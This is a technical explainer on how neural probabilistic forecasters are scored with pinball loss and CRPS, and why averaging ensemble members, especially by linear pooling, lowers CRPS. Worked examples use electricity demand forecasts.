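# Why averaging neural probabilistic forecasters improves quantile and CRPS scores, and when it does not

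## What neural probabilistic forecasters produce and how they are scored

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for every range of values that a future quantity might take, whereas a point forecast gives a single number. Grid operators, retailers and weather services want these probabilities because errors in one direction are usually worse than errors in the other. For example, running short of electricity is worse than having some to spare. Neural networks now make many of these forecasts. Training a network involves chance, so practitioners often train the same network several times and average the forecasts. The average usually scores better than the forecast from a single run. The reasons for this improvement, and the exceptions to it, depend on what the networks output and on how the pinball loss and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) are calculated.

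### The forecast distribution

A forecast of electricity demand at six o'clock tomorrow evening might be a normal distribution with a mean of 50 gigawatts (GW) and a standard deviation of 2 GW. Its cumulative distribution function, F(z), is the probability that demand is at or below z, so F(50) is 0.5 and F(52) is about 0.84. The quantile function, Q, inverts F, so Q(τ) is the smallest value at which F reaches τ. The 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles are about 47.4 GW and 52.6 GW, so the forecast puts 80% of its probability between them.

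F and Q carry the same information, but averaging several networks' F curves does not give the same result as averaging their Q curves, so there is more than one way to combine forecasts.

### Four kinds of output

Networks differ in how they describe the forecast distribution. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts current pretrained forecasters (networks trained once on a large collection of series, then applied to new ones) into four groups on this basis. All four kinds of output can be converted to a cumulative distribution function for each future time step.

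One option is to fix a family of distributions in advance and have the network output its parameters. DeepAR, developed at Amazon (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017), works this way. It is a recurrent network, which moves through the series one step at a time and carries an internal state forward. At each step it takes in the previous value and known facts such as the hour of the day, and it outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, or the two parameters of a negative binomial distribution when the data are counts. Training maximises the likelihood of the observed values. To forecast, DeepAR draws a random value from the distribution for the next step, feeds it back in as if it had been observed, and repeats this to the end of the horizon, which produces one sample path. Even if the network outputs a normal distribution at every step, the forecast distribution beyond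 the first step need not be normal. Salinas and colleagues drew 200 sample paths and estimated the quantiles from them. One of their test sets held the hourly electricity use of 370 customers, with a week of history as input and the next 24 hours as the target.

MQ-RNN needs neither a distribution family nor sampling. In *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster*, Wen, Torkkola and colleagues (2017) describe a recurrent network that takes the history as input and outputs every wanted quantile for every future hour at once. The network does not take its own forecasts as input, so early errors do not build up along the horizon. They tested it on Amazon's retail demand and on electricity price and load data from a public competition. Quantile output has since become the usual choice for pretrained forecasters. In *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026)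 list TimesFM, TiRex, Moirai 2.0, Chronos 2 and TTM-R3-PT as trained on the quantile loss, which is another name for the pinball loss. A quantile network outputs only the levels it was trained on, so one trained on the levels 0.1 to 0.9 has no output for the 0.99 quantile. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, warn that extrapolating that far is unreliable.

A network can also divide the range of possible values into bins and output a probability for each, as the original Chronos does. This turns forecasting into classification. Summing the bin probabilities from left to right gives F, which is a step function, or piecewise linear if the probability is spread evenly within each bin. Other networks output only samples. Sundial and TimeDiT generate whole future paths using methods borrowed from image generation, and F(z) is the fraction of paths at or below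 z.

Some questions can be answered only with sample paths. For example, the chance that total demand over the day exceeds some limit depends on whether high demand in the morning tends to be followed by high demand in the evening, and Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that separate hourly distributions do not determine that chance. Forecasters normally apply the pinball loss and the CRPS to one time step at a time, so the hourly distributions are enough to compute them.

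### Why two training runs differ

Training the same network twice on the same demand records can produce different forecasts. One run might forecast a mean of 50 GW for tomorrow evening and the other 51 GW, with slightly different spreads. Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, attribute such differences mainly to the random initial weights and to stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights on one small random batch of data after another, so the order of the data differs between runs. DeepAR adds another source of randomness because it samples its training windows at random, favouring series with large values.

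Different training paths can lead to different weights because a neural network's training loss has no single lowest point that all runs must reach. Many settings of the weights fit the past about equally well but give different forecasts for days that are rare in the record, such as a cold public holiday.

A deep ensemble is a set of networks of the same design, trained independently, and each network is a member. The part of a member's error that changes from one training run to the next is training noise. The rest is shared error. For example, if no member receives the temperature forecast as an input, they will all miss the same cold snap.

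Forecasts estimated from samples have sampling noise in addition to training noise. With 200 independent draws from the normal forecast above, the estimate of the 0.9 quantile has a standard error of about 0.24 GW. Taking more draws from the same network shrinks that error but does not reduce the difference between two trained networks.

### The pinball loss

The pinball loss grades one quantile. If the forecast for level τ is q and the outcome is y, the loss is

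τ · (y − q) when y is at or above q, and (1 − τ) · (q − y) when y is below q.

If the 0.9 quantile forecast is 52.6 GW and demand reaches 54.6 GW, the outcome is 2 GW above the forecast and the loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If demand is 50.6 GW, the error is also 2 GW, but the loss is only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The loss per gigawatt is nine times as large for outcomes above the 0.9 quantile because they should be rare.

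These weights make the true quantile the best answer. Raise q by a tiny amount. The loss goes up at the rate 1 − τ whenever the outcome falls below q, which happens with probability F(q) if F is now the true distribution, and it goes down at the rate τ the rest of the time. The net change in the expected loss is (1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)), which simplifies to F(q) − τ. It is zero exactly when q is the true τ quantile. At τ = 0.5 the loss is half the absolute error, and some authors double the whole formula to remove the half. (Readers who check the appendix of *DeepAR* should know that the formula printed there has the two weights swapped.)

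### The CRPS

The CRPS grades the whole distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define it as

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is a step function, equal to 0 for z below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. Each threshold z poses a yes-or-no question: will demand be at or below z? The forecast gives the probability F(z), the outcome gives 0 or 1, and the integral adds up the squared differences over all thresholds. Lower is better.

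The same number is also twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ L(τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1,

where L(τ) is the pinball loss of the forecast's own τ quantile. To see why, look at the levels whose quantiles lie above the outcome. Each charges 1 − τ for every unit of distance between y and Q(τ). A threshold z above y lies within that distance when τ is greater than F(z). Collecting the charges at z and doubling them gives twice the integral of 1 − τ from F(z) to 1, which is (1 − F(z))², the integrand of the first formula. For thresholds below the outcome the same argument gives F(z)².

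In its third form the score is a difference of two average distances:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X'|,

where X and X' are independent draws from the forecast. It follows from the first form on writing F² as F − F(1 − F) below the outcome, and (1 − F)² as (1 − F) − F(1 − F) above it. The leading parts integrate to E|X − y|, and F(1 − F) integrates to half of E|X − X'|. This version is convenient for forecasts that come as samples. It also explains what the second term is for. Scored on E|X − y| alone, a forecaster would do best by putting all the probability on the median and hiding the uncertainty.

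For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, there is a closed form, given by the statistician Gneiting. With w = (y − μ)/σ, and with Φ and φ for the standard normal distribution function and density,

CRPS = σ · [w(2Φ(w) − 1) + 2φ(w) − 1/√π].

If demand is 53 GW, the normal forecast of 50 ± 2 scores about 1.99. A point forecast of 50 would score 3, because the CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error. Both scores are in gigawatts, so they can be compared directly. If demand is exactly 50 GW, the normal forecast still scores 0.47, because it put probability on other values.

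If a forecast F is correct, the outcome y is another draw from F, so E|X − y| averages to E|X − X'| and the expected score is half of that. For a normal distribution, E|X − X'| equals 2σ/√π (*Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics*, 2024), so the expected CRPS is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, which is 1.13 GW in the example. If 2 GW is the true spread given everything the forecaster could know, no network or average of networks can have a lower expected score. Only the part of a score above this figure can be improved, so a gain reported as a percentage of the whole CRPS understates the percentage reduction in that part.

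Benchmarks mostly report a related score, the weighted quantile loss. It is the sum of the doubled pinball losses over all series and time steps, divided by the sum of the absolute outcomes to make large and small series comparable, and averaged over a grid of quantile levels. GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, also divides each model's loss by that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, computed the geometric mean of these ratios from July 2026 result files and got 0.853 for DeepAR and 0.485 for Chronos-2.

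The weighted quantile loss only approximates the CRPS, though *Chronicle* (2026), like much of this literature, treats the two as equivalent. For a correct normal forecast, twice the average pinball loss over the nine levels 0.1 to 0.9 is 0.617σ, about 9% above the CRPS of 0.564σ, because the grid leaves out the tails, where a correct forecast's losses are smallest. More importantly, changing a forecast only below its 0.1 quantile or above its 0.9 quantile changes the CRPS but not the nine-level score.

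### Proper scores

A score is proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected result by reporting a distribution other than the one they believe in. It is strictly proper if reporting any other distribution makes their expected result worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define scores so that higher is better, but most later work, including Waghmare and Ziegel, treats lower scores as better.

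The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. If outcomes follow a true distribution G, the expected score of a forecast F is

∫ G(1 − G) dz + ∫ (F − G)² dz.

The first integral is the floor described above and does not depend on the forecast. The second is the squared distance between the forecast and the true distribution, and it is zero only when they agree. In the demand example, a forecast with the correct mean but half the true standard deviation, 1 GW, raises the expected CRPS from 1.13 to 1.22. Doubling the standard deviation to 4 GW raises the score to 1.31. The pinball loss at a single level is proper in a weaker sense, because any forecast with the correct quantile at that level achieves the lowest expected loss, even if the rest of its distribution is wrong.

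Under a proper score, no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. But Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper scores can rank a pair of imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. A gain in CRPS therefore does not prove a gain in likelihood, which DeepAR is trained to maximize.

### Calibration and sharpness

A single score does not show what is wrong with a forecast, so forecasters look at calibration and sharpness, which Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) distinguish in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, over many evenings, demand should fall below the 0.9 quantile about 90% of the time. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast distributions are, and it can be measured without using the outcomes. Gneiting et al. recommend choosing the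 sharpest calibrated forecast.

The usual check on calibration is the probability integral transform, or PIT, which is the forecast's distribution function evaluated at the outcome, F(y). Under the forecast above, demand of 53 GW has a PIT value of 0.93. If the forecasts are calibrated, the histogram of these values is flat between 0 and 1. Overconfident forecasts are too narrow, so too many outcomes fall in their tails and the histogram is U-shaped. Underconfident forecasts are too wide, which produces a hump in the middle.

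A flat histogram can still mislead. A network that is overconfident for the next hour and underconfident for the next day can look calibrated when both horizons are pooled in one histogram, so *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* measures calibration separately at each horizon. Gneiting and colleagues show a deeper problem with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. For each forecast, they drew a mean from a standard normal distribution and then an outcome from a normal with that mean and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew the mean each time, while a "climatological" forecaster ignored it and always issued the long-run distribution, a normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both produced essentially flat histograms. The CRPS does distinguish them, with expected scores (σ/√π) of 0.56 for the ideal forecaster and 0.80 for the climatological one.

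## Ways to combine several forecasts into one set of quantiles

Suppose a grid operator has trained five networks, each of which produces a forecast distribution for tomorrow evening's demand. To publish one set of quantiles, the operator can average the five probabilities at each value of demand, or average the five values of demand at each quantile level. The members of a deep ensemble differ only by chance, so Schulz and Lerch give them equal weights. Unequal weights make sense mainly when members differ in quality.

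### Averaging probabilities

The linear pool takes the members' cumulative distribution functions, F₁ to F_M, as input and works in two steps.

1. At each value z, take the mean of the members' probabilities: F_LP(z) = (1/M) Σ F_m(z).
2. For each quantile level τ, find the smallest z at which F_LP(z) reaches τ.

The second step rarely has a formula, but the pool's τ quantile is easy to find numerically because it always lies between the smallest and largest of the members' τ quantiles. If z is below the smallest, every F_m(z) is less than τ, so their mean is too. If z equals the largest, every F_m(z) is at least τ, and so is their mean. A computer can repeatedly halve this range until it is narrow enough.

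Averaging the members' densities gives the same distribution, which is a mixture. A value can be drawn from it by picking a member at random and drawing from that member's forecast. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, interpret the members of a linear pool as alternative predictions of the future, each with some probability of being the true one.

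### Averaging quantiles

Quantile averaging needs no search. At each level τ, it takes the mean of the members' quantiles:

Q_QA(τ) = (1/M) Σ Q_m(τ).

Quantile averaging goes back to the biologist Vincent, who used it in the early 1900s, and some papers call it Vincentization. On a plot of the distribution functions with values on the horizontal axis, quantile averaging averages the curves horizontally, while the linear pool averages them vertically. *AutoGluon-TimeSeries* (Shchur, Turkmen and colleagues, 2023) describes an Amazon forecasting library that uses weighted quantile averaging to combine DeepAR with other models.

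Shandross and colleagues interpret the members here as uncertain estimates of a single true distribution, so they treat the differences between members as error that combining should cancel. This seems to describe training noise, but it does not determine which procedure forecasts better, because the members' own distributions may be too narrow or too wide.

### An example with two normal members

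Schulz and Lerch illustrate the difference with two normally distributed members that have means 7 and 10 and standard deviation 1. The members' 0.05 quantiles are 5.36 and 8.36, so quantile averaging gives 6.86. The linear pool's 0.05 quantile is the value at which the members' cumulative probabilities average 0.05. This value is 5.72, where the first member's cumulative probability is 0.10 and the second's is practically zero.

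Averaging the quantiles at every level gives N(8.5, 1), with a 90% interval from about 6.9 to 10.1. The linear pool also has mean 8.5, but its standard deviation is about 1.80 and its 90% interval runs from about 5.7 to 11.3. Its density has two peaks, near 7 and 10, with a dip between them. In *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting*, Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues (2022) warn about this dip and offer quantile averaging as the more robust alternative.

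Quantile averaging can give a range much more probability than any member does. Each member and the linear pool give about 30% probability to the range from 7.5 to 9.5, but quantile averaging gives it 68%. Concentrating probability in the middle is reasonable if the members' means differ only because of training noise, but it is harder to defend if one member has correctly learned that demand will be low and the other has not.

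The equal means are no accident. A distribution's mean is the integral of its quantile function over all levels, so averaging the quantile functions averages the means, and a mixture's mean is also the average of its members' means. The variances differ. For the linear pool,

variance = mean of the members' variances + variance of the members' means,

which is 1 + 1.5² = 3.25 in the example. There is no general formula for quantile averaging, but its variance is never larger than the pool's. When the members are normal, its standard deviation is the mean of theirs.

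An equal mixture of two normals with the same standard deviation, which is their linear pool, has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Forecasts from two training runs of the same network are usually closer together than that. For demand forecasts with means of 50 and 51 GW and standard deviations of 2 GW, the linear pool has a single peak and a 90% interval from 47.1 to 53.9 GW, compared with 47.2 to 53.8 GW for quantile averaging. The choice between the two methods matters more when the means are far apart relative to the standard deviations.

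### What averaging the outputs amounts to

People often average whatever numbers the networks output, so the method of combining forecasts depends on the type of output. Schulz and Lerch work out the method for three kinds of network.

If each network outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution, its quantile at a given level is μ + σz, where z is the standard normal quantile at that level. Averaging these quantiles over the networks gives the average μ plus z times the average σ, so averaging the two parameters gives exactly the same quantiles. The same holds for the logistic distribution and any other location-scale family, where all distributions are shifted and stretched copies of one shape.

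This works only when the standard deviation itself is averaged. If two members have standard deviations of 1 and 3, quantile averaging gives a standard deviation of 2. Averaging the variances gives 2.24 after taking the square root, and averaging the logarithms of the standard deviations gives 1.73 after exponentiating, so code that averages a network's raw outputs may not be averaging quantiles.

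Parameter averaging also fails outside location-scale families. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1980 proof by Thomas and Ross that these are the only families in which averaging the quantiles of members always gives another member. The negative binomial, which DeepAR uses for counts, is not a location-scale family. Averaging its two parameters produces another negative binomial, which in general is neither the quantile average nor the linear pool. Marcjasz and colleagues, whose best networks output a four-parameter distribution with adjustable skew and tails, combined the distributions rather than their parameters.

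The second kind of network outputs the coefficients α₀ to α_d of a quantile function built from Bernstein polynomials, a fixed set of smooth curves B₀ to B_d:

Q(τ) = Σ α_j B_j(τ).

The quantile function Q is linear in the coefficients, so averaging the coefficients also averages the quantiles. For networks that output the quantiles directly, like MQ-RNN, averaging the outputs is quantile averaging by definition.

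If all members forecast probabilities for the same bins, averaging the probability of each bin averages the distribution functions, which gives the linear pool. Quantile averaging takes more work. Each member's quantile function is piecewise linear, with breakpoints at that member's cumulative probabilities, and the average has a breakpoint wherever any member has one. The combined forecast therefore has finer bins than any of its members.

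The same ambiguity exists in software. The R package hubEnsembles, by Shandross and colleagues, has a function that takes the mean of the submitted numbers. The result is a quantile average if the members are stored as quantiles, and a linear pool if they are stored as cumulative or bin probabilities. Two teams could therefore run the same function on the same members and publish different forecasts.

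Unlike other forecast outputs, samples should not be averaged directly. Averaging pairs of independent draws from N(7,1) and N(10,1) gives a normal distribution with mean 8.5 and standard deviation 0.71, which is narrower than either member. Sorting each member's draws first, and then averaging draws of the same rank, approximates quantile averaging.

Averaging the networks' internal weights instead of their forecasts produces one new network. This network usually forecasts poorly if the runs started from different random weights, because the same hidden unit may learn different functions in different runs.

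### The original deep ensemble rule

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced the name "deep ensemble", and later papers disagree about which procedure it used. In its regression experiments, each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the paper recommends five networks by default. The combined forecast is an equal-weight mixture, also called the linear pool, which the paper then replaces with a single normal distribution of the same mean and variance to make quantiles easy to compute.

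In 2022 Schulz and Lerch classed this regression rule as a linear pool. In the 2026 journal version of their study, they and a third author, Lutz Köhler, say that it corresponds to quantile aggregation but does not fit directly into their framework. The later label is misleading about the spread. The rule returns a normal distribution, as quantile averaging would, but its variance includes the variance of the members' means, which quantile averaging drops. For the example members, the rule gives a standard deviation of 1.80, whereas quantile averaging gives 1.

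| Combination of N(7,1) and N(10,1) | Mean | Standard deviation | 50% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 8.5 | 1.80 | 7.0 to 10.0 | 5.7 to 11.3 |
| Quantile averaging | 8.5 | 1.00 | 7.8 to 9.2 | 6.9 to 10.1 |
| One normal with the pool's mean and variance | 8.5 | 1.80 | 7.3 to 9.7 | 5.5 to 11.5 |

The single normal fills in the dip between the peaks. Its 50% interval is narrower than the pool's and its 90% interval is slightly wider. The difference would be negligible if the members were as close together as the two demand forecasts.

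### Medians and other compromises

A mean is sensitive to one failed run. Suppose a third member converges badly and forecasts N(30,1). Quantile averaging then gives N(15.7,1), which is far from all three members, and the linear pool puts a third of its probability near 30. Taking the median of the three quantiles at each level gives N(10,1). Bracher, Koster and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to forecast*, computed mean and median ensembles of their students' weekly forecasts and note that the median is more robust to outliers. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) applies the mean and median to 23 quantile levels.

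With an odd number of members, taking the median of the quantiles gives the same forecast as taking the median of the probabilities. The median of the τ quantiles is at or below z exactly when a majority of members have their τ quantile at or below z. This is equivalent to a majority having F_m(z) of at least τ, and therefore to the median probability at z being at least τ. The mean of the median forecast may differ from the average of the members' means, and when members have different widths, the median forecast can match one member in the tails and another in the centre. With only two members, the median is the same as the mean.

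Other procedures lie between vertical and horizontal averaging. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) averages the distribution functions along sloping lines. In *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, Yu, Taylor and Meng let the slope change across the distribution because they found that one procedure can do better in the tails and the other in the centre. These methods add parameters, which are usually chosen by fitting them to past forecasts.

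### When the members give only a few quantiles

Many pretrained forecasters output quantiles at nine levels, 0.1 to 0.9. Quantile averaging takes these nine numbers from each member and returns one number per level. Bracher and colleagues, who collected five quantiles per forecast, call it much more practical than the linear pool for this reason.

Taking the mean or median at each level also keeps the quantiles in order if every member's quantiles are in order. But a network that outputs its levels separately can produce quantiles that cross, such as a 0.8 quantile of 53.0 GW and a 0.9 quantile of 52.6 GW. Averaging removes the crossing if the other members have large enough gaps between those two quantiles. If it does not, the standard repairs are sorting, which swaps the two values, and isotonic regression, which finds the closest values in the right order. In this example, isotonic regression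 would set both quantiles to 52.8 GW. *TimeCopilot* (2025) uses isotonic regression in an ensemble of three pretrained models, Chronos-2, TimesFM and TiRex.

Fakoor and colleagues prove that neither repair can increase the pinball loss summed over the levels, whatever the outcome. If demand is 55 GW, the crossed pair has a loss of 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 3.76, and the sorted pair has 0.8 × 2.4 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 3.72. The repair takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to leave it out.

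The linear pool needs more than nine quantiles from each member, because it averages the members' probabilities at the same value z, and their quantiles fall at different values. The hubEnsembles package handles this in three steps.

1. Draw a smooth increasing curve through each member's quantiles, and extend it beyond the outermost ones with the tail of a standard distribution, by default the normal.
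2. Take an evenly spread sample from each member's curve.
3. Put the samples together and read off the quantiles.

Other groups make simpler assumptions. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, an evaluation of COVID-19 projections, describes a linear pool built from 23 quantiles by straight-line interpolation. The method sets each member's cumulative probability to 0 below its 0.01 quantile and to 1 above its 0.99 quantile, which affects only the far tails.

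On a grid of nine levels, the same assumption can make the linear pool much too narrow, because it sets each member's probability to 0 below its 0.1 quantile and to 1 above its 0.9 quantile. For the demand forecasts with means of 50 and 51 GW and standard deviations of 2 GW, the correct linear pool has an 80% interval from 47.86 to 53.14 GW. Under the assumption, the second member's probability is 0 below 48.44 GW, so the pool reaches 0.1 only when the first member reaches 0.2, at 48.32 GW. The interval becomes 48.32 to 52.68 GW, which is 4.4 GW wide, although each member's own interval is 5.1 GW wide. Anyone comparing the two procedures on nine-level forecasts should check how the linear pool's tails were built, since an assumed tail can reverse the usual order of widths.

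### Pooling sample paths

DeepAR, a recurrent network, feeds each drawn value back in as input, so after the first hour every sample path has its own parameters and there is no single pair of parameters per hour to average. The natural way to combine such networks is to pool their sample paths.

1. Draw K sample paths from each of the M members.
2. Put all M × K paths into one set.
3. At each time step, sort the values and read off the quantiles.

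As K grows, the result approaches the linear pool at every time step. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, combine the networks of Google DeepMind's weather model FGN this way. They trained four networks and drew 14 global forecasts from each, 56 in total. Each forecast covers 15 days in six-hour steps, and a single network generates all of it.

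Using the same network for every step of a path preserves that network's tendencies. If a network tends to forecast high temperatures, its paths will be warm for all 15 days, and the pooled set will include that possibility. Picking a new network at random for every step would give the same pool at the first step, but afterwards the networks' tendencies would partly cancel along each path.

Pooling also increases the number of samples, which can make the ensemble look better than it is. Computing the CRPS as if K independent draws from a correct forecast were the whole distribution raises the expected score by a fraction 1/K, or about 7% for 14 draws and 2% for 56. A fair comparison therefore sets the 56 pooled paths against 56 paths from a single network.

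Pooled paths keep the dependence between time steps, which is lost when quantiles are averaged step by step. Suppose that demand in each of 24 hours has a standard deviation of 2 GW, and the operator wants the chance that the day's total exceeds its mean by more than 24 GWh. The same hourly quantiles are consistent with very different answers. If the hours are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 9.8 GWh and the chance is 0.7%. If all the hours rise and fall together, the standard deviation is 48 GWh and the chance is 31%.

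A linear pool computed separately for each hour also loses the dependence between hours. *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (2026) tests equal-weight pools of eight and thirteen forecasters' distribution functions. On a benchmark scored with trajectories, it draws 25 trajectories from each pool, sampling each step independently.

Recovering paths from separate quantiles for each time step requires a model of the dependence between steps. This is usually a copula, a joint distribution for the probability levels at the different steps. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026) describes the common Gaussian version, which draws correlated normal variables, converts them to probability levels, and looks up each level in the forecast's quantile function. *PathFM* (2026) compares several copulas on the quantiles of Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3. The best is a simple one that estimates the correlation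 between neighbouring time steps from each series' own history, and it beats drawing every step independently.

The pooled paths from an ensemble of recurrent networks already contain information about how demand in different hours is related. Ensemble copula coupling, one of the methods that Perez-Diaz and colleagues list, draws values from each hour's distribution and arranges them in the rank order of a reference set of paths. If the pooled paths were the reference, an operator could use averaged quantiles for each hour and still have whole paths. For example, the path with the seventh-highest demand at six o'clock would receive the seventh-highest value drawn from the averaged distribution for that hour.

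## Why averaging probabilities lowers the CRPS

The linear pool averages the members' probabilities at every threshold, and the CRPS integrates a forecast's squared error over all thresholds. To explain the improvement, we can therefore work out how averaging affects the squared error at one threshold, then integrate over all of them.

### A single threshold

Fix a threshold z. Let p_m be member m's probability that the outcome is at or below z, and let o be 1 if it is and 0 if it is not. The weights w_m are positive and sum to one, so the pool's probability is p̄ = Σ w_m p_m. Each member's error splits into two parts:

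p_m − o = (p_m − p̄) + (p̄ − o).

Square both sides and take the weighted mean over the members. The cross term is 2(p̄ − o) Σ w_m (p_m − p̄), which is zero because deviations from a mean cancel. Rearranging what remains gives

(p̄ − o)² = Σ w_m (p_m − o)² − Σ w_m (p_m − p̄)².

The pool's squared error equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their probabilities.

For the two members N(7,1) and N(10,1), the probabilities of an outcome below 8 are 0.841 and 0.023, so the equally weighted pool's probability is 0.432. If the outcome is above 8, the members' squared errors average 0.3542 and the pool's is 0.1867. If it is below 8, the figures are 0.4901 and 0.3226. The difference is 0.1675 in both cases. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the same identity to yes-or-no questions, where there is only one probability to score.

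### The whole distribution

Integrating both sides over z turns the squared errors into CRPS values:

CRPS(F_LP, y) = Σ w_m CRPS(F_m, y) − D, where D = ∫ Σ w_m (F_m(z) − F_LP(z))² dz.

D is the disagreement among the members. A variance is also half the mean squared difference between two independent draws, so D is a sum over pairs of members:

D = Σ_{i<j} w_i w_j ∫ (F_i(z) − F_j(z))² dz.

With two equally weighted members, D is a quarter of the integrated squared difference between their distribution functions. D is never negative, and it is zero only if all the members issue the same distribution. Because D does not depend on the outcome y, a grid operator can calculate today exactly how much lower the pool's CRPS will be tomorrow than the average CRPS of its members, before any of the scores are known.

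For the two example members D is 0.472, and the pool's score is 0.472 below the average wherever the outcome falls:

| Outcome | CRPS of N(7,1) | CRPS of N(10,1) | Average | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.234 | 2.437 | 1.335 | 0.863 |
| 8.5 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.522 |
| 12 | 4.436 | 1.453 | 2.944 | 2.472 |

The CRPS equals E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X'|, where X and X' are independent draws from the forecast and y is the outcome. A draw from the pool is a draw from a randomly picked member, so the pool's first term is the average of the members' first terms. The whole gain comes from the second term, which measures the forecast's spread and is 0.564 for each member and 1.036 for the pool. The extra spread that improves the pool's score can also leave it underconfident.

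### How large the disagreement is

If the members are normal, with means a distance δ apart and s² = σ₁² + σ₂², the integral for a pair has a closed form, which Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, gives in an appendix:

∫ (F₁ − F₂)² dz = s√(2/π) · exp(−δ²/(2s²)) + δ(2Φ(δ/s) − 1) − (σ₁ + σ₂)/√π.

For the demand forecasts with means of 50 and 51 GW and standard deviations of 2 GW, the integral is 0.140 GW and D is 0.035 GW. That is about 3% of the expected CRPS of a correct forecast with this spread, which is 1.13 GW. Moving the means 2 GW apart nearly quadruples D, to 0.135 GW, because D grows roughly with the square of the gap when the gap is small. Differences in width also increase D. For example, it is 0.067 GW for two forecasts that share a mean of 50 GW but have standard deviations of 1 and 3 GW.

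D can vary widely between forecast dates. Krüger pooled two forecasts of US inflation, one from a survey of professional forecasters and one from a statistical model. For the current quarter, disagreement made up 7% of the pool's expected score on average, but 47% in the last quarter of 2008 and 52% in the second quarter of 2020.

### From squared error to other scores

The identity is older than its use for distributions. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for networks that output a single number. The squared error of the average output is the average squared error minus the variance of the outputs. They called this variance the ambiguity, and neural network researchers call the result the ambiguity decomposition. Economists knew the result earlier, and Krüger traces it at least to a 1983 paper by Engle.

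Krogh and Vedelsby also used the ambiguity to choose new training examples, which is possible because it does not depend on the outcome. An ensemble's squared error cannot be negative, so the members' average squared error is at least as large as the ambiguity. Inputs on which the networks disagree strongly therefore have large average errors, which makes them good candidates for training. Krogh and Vedelsby tested this with five networks learning a square wave. At each step they drew 800 random inputs and added the one with the highest ambiguity to the training set. The ensemble's error fell faster than when they added examples at random. The same bound holds for the CRPS, with D in place of the ambiguity. However, low disagreement does not guarantee low error, since members that agree may all be wrong.

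Krüger had noted the CRPS version in a 2013 thesis, and the 2026 paper proves it for every kernel score. A kernel score has the form

S(F, y) = E L(X, y) − ½ E L(X, X'),

where L measures how far apart two values are and satisfies a technical condition called negative definiteness. Setting L to the absolute difference gives the CRPS, and setting it to the squared difference gives the squared error of the forecast mean. If X and y are vectors and L is the distance between them, the result is the energy score, which grades a joint forecast of several quantities. The proof is the same each time: the first term averages exactly, and the second produces D. So the guarantee extends to pooled sample paths of 24 hourly demands, provided that the energy score grades them as whole paths.

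The CRPS integrates the pinball loss over all quantile levels, and the linear pool's gain is certain only after that integration. The pinball loss at a single level is not a kernel score, so the pool's loss at that level can exceed the members' average loss. The example members have 0.9 quantiles of 8.28 and 11.28, and the pool's is 10.84. If the outcome is 7, the members' losses at this level average 0.278 and the pool's loss is 0.384.

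This matters for benchmarks that score forecasts at nine quantile levels. If two members agree at eight of the nine, the pool matches them there, so its total score can differ from theirs only because of the ninth, where it may score worse. In *A Verifier from the Past*, Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) run one pretrained forecaster on several altered versions of the same history and pool the results. They note that the CRPS guarantee covers the full mixture but not the nine quantiles they take from it.

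### The log score

DeepAR is trained to minimise the log score, minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome. The pool's density there is the mean of the members' densities. The logarithm of a mean is never less than the mean of the logarithms, so the pool's score is again at least as good as the members' average score. A score is called convex if, as here, the score of an average forecast never exceeds the average of the forecasts' scores.

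The log score gain depends on the outcome, because it is the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic to the geometric mean of the members' densities at that point. In the example, it is 1.57 at an outcome of 7, 4.56 at 12, and zero at 8.5, where the two densities are equal. The CRPS gain is 0.472 at all three outcomes.

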